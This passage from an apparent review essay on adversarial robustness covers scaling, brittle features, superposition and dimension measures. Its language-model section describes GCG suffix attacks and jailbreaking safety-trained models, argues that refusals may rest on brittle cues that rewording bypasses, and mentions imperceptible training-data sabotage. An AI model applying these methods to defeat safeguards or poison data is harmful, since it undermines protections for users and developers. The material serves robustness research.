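The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common in 2024. This is an extrapolation across about nine orders of magnitude, so the exact amount of computation means little. The 90% ceiling has some independent support from a test of human accuracy. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the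 best network. Assuming people would also correctly classify every picture the network did, their average accuracy would be about 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of those pictures invalid because the attack had either made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one picture labeled "horse". Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Part of the apparent limit on robustness therefore comes from a flaw in the threat model, which allows changes that alter the right answer, and adding parameters wouldn't fix that flaw.

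The CIFAR-10 tables of Croce and colleagues include a nearly clean test of model size. A 2021 project trained three networks on the same 100 million generated images, and robust accuracy rose with size from 58.50% to 63.38% and then 66.10%. But within a single design, WideResNet-28-10, different training methods and data produced results from 54.92% to 67.73%, a wider range than across the three sizes. The smallest of the three networks also did slightly better than a network of the largest design trained without extra images, which scored 57.14%.

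*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, found from both theory and experiments that a robust model needs more training examples than a merely accurate one, and more still when the inputs have more dimensions. High-dimensional inputs therefore seem to increase both the data and the parameters a robust model needs, and experiments that increase both together can't separate their effects.

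### Pruned networks

A network that stays robust after pruning has removed many of its weights might seem to refute a law that ties robustness to the number of parameters.

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues list a network pruned with the HYDRA method at 57.14% robust accuracy and an unpruned network of the same design at 59.53%. Pruning may therefore have lowered robust accuracy by about 2.4 points, although the two networks could differ in other ways.

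Very sparse networks also do well on a different test. RobustBench puts a group of networks, each with 95% of its weights removed, at the top of its table for common corruptions such as fog and blur, with 92.78% accuracy. A single network of this kind reaches 90.94%. But no attacker chooses these corruptions, and resisting them is a different skill from resisting an attacker. In one example that Croce and colleagues give, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of pictures in heavy fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over all types of corruption, adversarial training does help.)

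The pruning results don't contradict the law. It gives a minimum number of parameters, and a network that loses weights without losing much robustness had more than it needed. The 79-million-parameter network that beat one of 267 million is similar evidence of excess parameters. To contradict the law, a pruned network would have to fit noisy labels below the noise level and be smoother than its remaining weights allow. There is little reason to think that a network that fails on 43% of attacked pictures does both. The bound with explicit constants is also hundreds of times weaker than the round formula, so only a very small network could contradict it.

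Pruning shows that a network may need capacity both to represent a robust solution and for training to find one. A small network may be able to represent a robust solution that training finds only by starting from a larger network. The law concerns only representation. If training needs the extra capacity, the size at which adversarial training starts to work is a poor guide to the size that robustness requires, which is another reason for caution about the MNIST jump.

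### Language models

The evidence that size alone makes models more robust is weaker for language models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, reported in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) that larger models tended to be harder to attack, but only slightly and unreliably. Chance differences, such as which late snapshot of a model the researchers started from, could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

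The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tasks had two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text, using gradients to choose tokens that make the model change its answer. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones.

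On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and in a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Differences in accuracy on unaltered text do not explain these results. On spam, for instance, the smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

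Howe and colleagues did find steady improvement with size in one test, in which they tried to trick safety-trained Qwen2.5 models into answering harmful questions. They attribute the improvement to the safety training, because larger models learn more from each example of it.

Their experiments with adversarial training fit that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. Within five rounds, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level, but more computing in total because each round takes more.

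FAR.AI's earlier report suggested that robustness levels off at a lower level in small models than in large ones, but cautioned that the small models had received much less compute. In the full study, attack success fell below 5% for models of every size after enough training rounds, so even a model with 7.6 million parameters can learn to resist this attack on these tasks. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. These results count somewhat against the capacity version of the high-dimension hypothesis, though sorting emails is much easier than deciding which of all possible requests to refuse.

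Size had a clearer benefit when Howe and colleagues moved the attack tokens. After training on attacks at the end of the text, large models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Larger models also did not always generalize better. After training only on random tokens, small models became somewhat more resistant to GCG, but large models gained little. This reversed a finding in the earlier report.

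Attacking a larger model also takes more compute, since the attacker has to run it many times. At every size tested, however, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could disappear if the trend continues.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about chat models. It measured how much computing an attacker needs to make Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. Attacking the larger models took more computing, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not increase in proportion, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. An attack can need more computing simply because the model takes more computing to run, even if the model is no harder to fool.

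### The same network with and without adversarial training

A WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 0.00% under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Croce and colleagues' tables gets 67.73% right under attack. The two networks have essentially the same number of parameters, so the difference comes from training. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.00% under attack and an adversarially trained one scores 34.96%.

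Whether a larger model is more robust also depends on the strength of the training attack. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained a medium and a large version of one network against a one-step attack. The large version was less robust, at 43.78% compared with 45.24% for the medium version, but it reached 47.60% when trained against a two-step attack.

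Adversarial training usually makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or the closest matching design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on such pictures. Scale may recover some of this loss. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter network classifies 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, more than any robust network in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table, although its much larger training set is probably part of the reason.

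Larger models seem to be more robust mostly because training against attacks works better on them. They can learn from fewer attacked examples, and in image classification they usually end up more robust if they also have enough data. Without this training, adding parameters has done little for image classifiers and has brought only inconsistent gains for language models. Even with it, the gains are mostly limited to attacks similar to those used in training.

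## Robust and brittle features

If two networks of the same design can score 0% and 68% under the same attack, they must have learned different things. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference in a way that supports the second premise of the high-dimension hypothesis. It argues that pictures contain patterns that do predict the label, but that people don't notice and a tiny change can reverse. Ordinary training picks up these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an attacker then reverses them.

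### Useful, robust and brittle

A feature, in this account, is any function *f* that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two categories, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

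It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes. A brittle feature is useful but fails the second test even with γ = 0, so the attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

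*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a simple formula for features that measure position along a single direction. If the attacker can move an input a total distance ε, and the data have standard deviation *s* along the direction, the correlation that survives the attack is the original correlation minus ε/*s*. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.6 and the attacker can move inputs by 0.5. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature's direction and 0.1 along the second's, the formula gives 0.35 for the first feature and −4.4 for the second.

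Goh also found a flaw in the definition. An equal mixture of the robust feature from this example and an unrelated, useless feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a correlation of about 0.42, but the attack lowers this by about 3.5. The mixture is therefore brittle by the definition, although all its predictive power comes from the robust half. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has brittle features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't quite capture what they mean, so the case for brittle features depends mostly on their experiments.

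### Pictures that keep only what a robust network uses

One experiment tried to remove the brittle features from CIFAR-10 and then train a network in the ordinary way. Ilyas and colleagues built the new training set as follows:

1. Adversarially train a network on the original pictures.
2. For each picture, record the activations in the network's last hidden layer, from which its final linear step picks a category.
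3. Take another training picture at random and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Give the adjusted picture the label of the picture from step 2.

The starting picture in step 3 is unrelated to the label, so only the features that the robust network uses should help to predict the label, and whatever remains of the picture shouldn't. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a second set in the same way, but with an ordinary network in step 1.

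| Training method | Training pictures | Unaltered test pictures | Attack distance 0.25 | Attack distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary | Filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary | Filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The attack distance is the total distance an attack moves an image, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2.3 on the usual 0–255 scale.

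The network in the third row was trained without any attacks, yet it classified nearly half of the test pictures correctly at distance 0.25. The control classified almost none correctly, so the filtering procedure alone doesn't explain this. Vulnerability seems to depend on the data as well as the training method.

Later work makes this result look weaker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found limited robustness in such networks under AutoAttack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Under this attack, the network trained on filtered pictures got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

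To find the cause, Crawford and colleagues filtered the pictures a second time, through the network that had learned from the filtered set. The results looked like pictures filtered through an ordinary network, so the new network apparently relied on brittle features too. Their explanation is that a network can classify the same picture using either robust or brittle features, so cleaning the data doesn't determine which kind it learns.

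### Mislabeled pictures that teach the right answer

The better-known experiment tests whether brittle features alone are enough to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. For each training picture, they chose a target category, changed the picture slightly so that the network put it in that category, and replaced its label with the target. They limited each change to a distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a subset of ImageNet. To a person, nearly all of the resulting pictures look mislabeled. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

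| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-category subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Mislabeled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Mislabeled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on a test with nine equally sized categories. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the random-target method to medical images and found useful brittle features there too.

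With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its new label, so the new network must have learned from the small changes. But those changes could include faint traces of robust features. If the target is "cat", the attack may make a picture of a truck very slightly more cat-like in a way that people would also recognize. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-target pictures. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Some of the 63.3% therefore probably comes from robust features, and a better classifier might find more of them.

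The fixed-target version avoids the problem. Each category gets the label of the next one in the list, so every bird has the label "cat" and every cat has the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would label a test bird "cat" and score close to zero. To label it "bird", the network must have learned more from the small changes than from the visible content. Goh's robust features scored 6.81% on this version, which is below chance, and Goh agreed that brittle features plausibly account for most of the network's accuracy.

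The same reasoning rules out Goh's mixtures of a robust feature and a useless one. The attack would have reversed only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked images would have linked the robust part to the wrong label and failed the test.

Results from the fixed-target method vary. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran got 23.7% or 33.2%, depending on the type of attack, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 21.9%. All are well above chance, though, so the basic finding seems secure.

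Brittle features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because two networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures.

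Nakkiran points out that the experiment implies a way to sabotage training data. Someone who imperceptibly altered every CIFAR-10 training image, while leaving the labels correct, could make the resulting network assign images to a neighboring category 43.7% of the time.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. The points in each category form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. One cloud is centered at μ and the other at −μ, and both have the same spread, given by a covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier assigns a point *x* to a category by the sign of

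$$x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each direction by its variance, so the classifier in effect measures distance relative to how much the data vary. A small step therefore counts as a large one in directions where the data hardly vary. This makes the classifier vulnerable, because the attacker's limit is on ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

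Suppose the inputs have two coordinates. Coordinate A has class centers at ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while coordinate B has class centers at ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. B is the better cue because its centers are two standard deviations from zero, while A's are only one. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of A + 40B and is right 98.7% of the time. But an attacker can push a point from the center of its class to the decision boundary by moving it only 0.125.

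Training against an attacker leaves μ unchanged and replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. (The formula solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem that is nearly exact in high dimensions, so two coordinates can only illustrate it.) If 1/λ is 0.25, A's variance rises from 1 to about 1.46 and B's from 0.0025 to about 0.28. The classifier becomes roughly 0.69A + 0.36B. The attacker must now move a central point by 0.93, over seven times as far, but accuracy on unaltered points falls to about 85%.

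Robustness here reduces accuracy but requires no extra parameters, since both classifiers have two weights. Neither memorizes anything, so the law of robustness doesn't apply. More data wouldn't help, because B really is the better cue. Ilyas and colleagues note that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. They describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and brittle.

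### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

Brittle features don't account for every adversarial example. Nakkiran designed an attack that had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but its pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran used the new pictures in the fixed-target experiment, the trained network scored 2.5% on the normal test. It had learned the visible content instead, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. These adversarial examples seem to exploit quirks, or "bugs", of one network.

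Nakkiran also built a dataset with no brittle pattern. Every picture is either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The law of robustness describes this kind of failure, since fitting the wrong labels forces the function to be steep. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

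Vulnerability therefore has at least two sources, brittle features and bugs, and removing one can leave the other. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed brittle features were the only cause, and that fixing bugs will not make networks robust as long as brittle features remain.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each type is. They retrained an attacked CIFAR-10 network four times from different random starting points and checked whether the attack also changed the copies' outputs. If those outputs changed by less than a tenth of their normal difference between pictures of the two categories, the attack had probably used a bug.

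| Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | Share of successful attacks below the cutoff, ordinary network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary because bugs and brittle features probably lie on a continuum, but the trend is clear. Very weak attacks on ordinary networks mostly use bugs, while attacks at the strength common in benchmarks almost always use features. Against an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks at strength 8 still fell below the cutoff, and the share dropped to 3.5% only at strength 32.

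Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network toward weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But an attacker did not need a larger change than before to alter the network's features, while adversarial training roughly quadrupled the change required. Someone who tested only against weak attacks might wrongly conclude that sharpness-aware minimization had made the features more robust.

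### How real the brittle patterns are

Li and colleagues doubt that brittle features should count as features. They trained models on the CIFAR-10 pictures filtered through an ordinary network, using methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture or removing noise from it. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the category from what each model had learned, and compared the result with that of the same method trained on the original pictures. For the method that did worst, the filtered pictures gave 31% of the original accuracy. Pictures filtered through a robust network gave at least 79% of the original accuracy with every method.

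Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They may be right, but the filtered pictures contained only what a label-trained network uses, so models trained in other ways could have their own brittle features. The result doesn't conflict with the main claim of Ilyas and colleagues, because a shortcut that works only for classification is still enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

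Springer and colleagues suspect that many brittle features are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than unrelated artifacts of the dataset. To check this, they trained networks on mislabeled pictures, where only brittle features should help, and tested them on pictures filtered through robust networks, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds were separate, the networks should do no better than chance. With fixed targets, they scored between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and between 22% and 24% on nine ImageNet categories. The CIFAR-10 effect is small, and Crawford and colleagues' finding complicates the test, because if filtered pictures still contain brittle patterns, the networks could have used those. Under either explanation, robust and brittle features are hard to separate.

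Brittle cues can mislead a network even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 pictures that the robust one got wrong, and the reverse was true of 2,140. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. Some recovery is to be expected, because the study selected pictures that the ordinary network got wrong, and almost any change could correct a few borderline cases.

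In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail from these pictures onto others, and the network gave the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. This fits the idea that brittle cues are entangled with the rest of the picture and mislead the network only in combination with it.

### Features that share directions

A rival account puts the weakness in how a network stores its features. A layer with *n* units has only *n* perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more than *n* features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm, because only a few features are active at once. If feature *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and direction **v**ᵢ, and each direction has length 1, then what the network reads for feature *j* is

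$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1. If an attacker raises the activation of each by 0.1, the reading for *j* rises by 0.5, even though the activation of *j* itself hasn't changed. Small changes to many features add up here, as small changes to many pixels do in the panda example.

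Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks become vulnerable to attack because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have units. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more features and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features they represented. In ResNet18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a small number of active features could reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction worked better for robust versions of the network, and attacked pictures activated up to four times as many features as clean ones. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could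 not show that it caused the vulnerability there.

They also have an explanation for the mislabeled pictures. An attack toward "cat" activates a mix of useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network can learn from these features. The experiment is therefore consistent with both accounts.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derived the best attack on a simple linear network from the overlaps among its features. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks carried over between separately trained networks 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, but only 5% of the time when the arrangement was unconstrained. When the network had one dimension per category, so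 that no features had to overlap, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example.

The artificial task limits how far that last result generalizes. Its input consists of evidence for each category and the label is the category with the most evidence, so the data contain no brittle cue for an attacker to reverse, whereas real pictures probably do. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With two dimensions for the ten categories, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

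The two accounts may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for brittle features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, which left fewer features to share its 20 units. In this picture, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing brittle features. However, the setup made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attacker could move the input by several times the largest value a weak feature could take.

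### What the theory predicts about safety training

On all of these accounts, ordinary training does not favor robust features. A pattern that predicts the training labels lowers the loss just as much whether or not it would survive an attack. The same should hold for a language model that learns to refuse harmful prompts. If certain words or a certain tone separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in training, the model can lower its loss by relying on them, and rewording a prompt may then get around the refusal. To get robust refusals, developers have to include attacks in the training objective or constrain the model in some other way.

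This prediction is about changed inputs, but it may also apply to tampering, because fine-tuning on refusals doesn't reward a model for still refusing after someone edits its weights. However, the definition of a brittle feature covers only changes to the input, and refusals may not depend on a cue that is brittle in a similar sense.

The theory also doesn't specify how many features a robust model needs. Its definitions apply to one feature at a time, so a classifier could be robust with a single feature or brittle with thousands. In the two-coordinate example, at the center of a cloud, the ordinary classifier gets 80% of its score from B, and the robust one gets about 95% from A. Robust training changed which coordinate the classifier mainly relied on, not how many it used. In Elimadi's toy network, the robust model kept fewer features than the ordinary one. Brittle features support the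 premise that training picks up easily learned cues, but they give no reason to expect the robust replacements to take up more dimensions.

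## Whether robust classifiers use more dimensions or fewer

The dimension version of the high-dimension hypothesis predicts that robust networks use more internal directions than fragile ones. In most measurements on image classifiers, robust networks seem to have fewer dimensions. But the studies used "dimension" for different quantities, and one of these can rise while another falls.

### Four quantities

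| Quantity | Location | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *p* | Weights | The adjustable numbers in the model |
| Effective dimensionality | Weights | The combinations of parameters that the data pin down |
| Rank of representations | Activations | The independent directions in which a layer's activations vary from input to input |
| Dimension of a class region | Inputs | The independent directions in which inputs can vary while the model confidently puts them in one class |

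The encoding dimension in the hypothesis is closest to the rank of representations, but the two can differ. A layer's activations may vary in hundreds of directions while only one of them affects a particular behavior.

In real data almost every direction has some variance, if only from noise, so simply counting directions says little. Researchers instead use measures that give weak directions less weight. One is stable rank, which for a cloud of points is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. Another is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, it is

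$$ \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 90 others. Its ordinary rank is 91. Its stable rank, the total variance divided by the largest, is 100/10 = 10. Its participation ratio is 10,000/190, or about 53, because the 90 weaker directions together hold most of the variance. If all 91 variances were equal, all three measures would be 91. Two studies that use different measures can therefore report very different numbers for the same data.

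### The images a network puts in a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, which is the set of all possible images, including meaningless ones, that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so this set is a region in 3,072-dimensional space.

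They sample the region for "cat" by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio of up to a million such samples. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In *d* dimensions, the chance that the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first is 1 in 2^*d*, so the two distances become more alike as *d* grows. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with dimension, so it gives only a lower bound for class regions.

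| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Class region of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Class regions of the most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional class regions. The trend was similar on ImageNet. The regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, while photographs of one class had a ratio of about 20. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, also had very high-dimensional regions. Its region for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

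Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. They call this exponential misalignment. Nearly all of the sampled images look like noise, and the exceptions come from the most robust networks. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

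They explain the link to adversarial examples with a toy model in which the class region is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2$$

where *R* is a kind of average radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because the image can't get any closer by moving within the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills every dimension. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8 out of 255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, so the model illustrates the trend but doesn't account for attacks this small.

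### What the sampling measures

Strictly speaking, a class region has as many dimensions as the space around it. If a network's output changes continuously and it gives an image a probability above 0.9, it does the same for every image close enough to that one, in all 3,072 directions. A robust network must also give the same answer throughout a small box around each image. The participation ratio therefore measures the shape of the cloud of samples, which can be long in some directions and thin in others.

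That shape depends partly on the sampling method. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to label random noise "cat", so the samples stay close to the noise they started from. A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what the study found for the ordinary network. The search has to change the noise much more before a robust network labels it "cat", so the samples lose more of their original randomness. Some of the correlation between robustness and dimension may therefore reflect the fact that robust networks are harder to push into a class. Salvatore and colleagues found that starting from real photographs gives similar distances to the region, but that doesn't show that the dimension would also be similar.

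The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the difference. Robust networks typically give the right class a probability of 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. A 90% cutoff therefore requires unusually high confidence from a robust network but fairly typical confidence from an ordinary one.

A network can become much more robust without the dimension of its regions falling close to that of real photographs. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog".

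### Parameters that the data pin down

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured effective dimensionality, which concerns the weights. It is based on the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. If the loss curves steeply along some combination of parameters, the data determine that combination precisely. If it is almost flat, the combination could take many values without affecting the predictions. With λᵢ now standing for the curvatures, the effective dimensionality is

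$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

where *z* is a constant that sets how much curvature counts as steep. With *z* = 1 and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the three terms are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The model has three parameters but an effective dimensionality of 1.5.

Among off-the-shelf networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, those with a lower effective dimensionality usually kept more of their accuracy under attack. Within most families, larger models had a lower effective dimensionality. The exceptions were the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets, which showed no clear trend with size. These comparisons provide little evidence about strong attacks, because ordinarily trained networks classify almost no images correctly at the attack strength benchmarks usually use.

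The results for adversarial training are clearer. In three network designs, one form of it reduced effective dimensionality by 19% to 24%, and by 29% to 31% when combined with extra data. After removing outliers, Khachaturov and Mullins found that a drop of 10 in effective dimensionality was associated with a gain of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of accuracy that classifiers kept under attack.

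However, that form of training, adversarial weight perturbation, also shifts the weights in whichever direction most increases the loss. This pushes the network toward flat regions, so we would expect measured curvature to fall. Flatness alone probably doesn't make a network robust. Sharpness-aware minimization also seeks flat regions, but Crawford and colleagues found that it helped mainly against very weak attacks. Khachaturov and Mullins say their results don't establish a causal link.

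### Forcing representations into fewer dimensions

The studies described so far compared networks that happened to differ in dimension. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) ran a better test in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* by changing the dimension directly. They trained networks on ordinary pictures, with no attacks, and added a penalty that pushed a chosen layer's activations into a low-dimensional subspace.

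The penalty uses an extra matrix *W* that the training procedure keeps at a low rank, such as 100. It adds an adjustable offset to each activation vector **a**, then measures how much multiplying by *W* changes the result. Multiplying by a low-rank matrix can leave all these vectors unchanged only if they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so reducing the penalty pushes them into one. Shrinking the activations toward zero would also reduce the penalty, so a second penalty prevents this. *W* is not needed after training.

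Under a 20-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, an ordinary ResNet-50 reportedly classified 31.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and the low-rank version 78.5%. Both scored 95.4% on unaltered pictures. If these numbers were right, the low-rank network would be more robust than any network in the CIFAR-10 tables of Croce and colleagues.

They are almost certainly too high. The study's other results suggest gradient masking, where the defense makes a weakness harder for gradient-based attacks to find but doesn't remove it.

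| Largest change per value (out of 255) | Low-rank ResNet-50, attack computed on the network itself | Low-rank ResNet-50, attack computed on an undefended network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20 | 76.6% | 20.6% |

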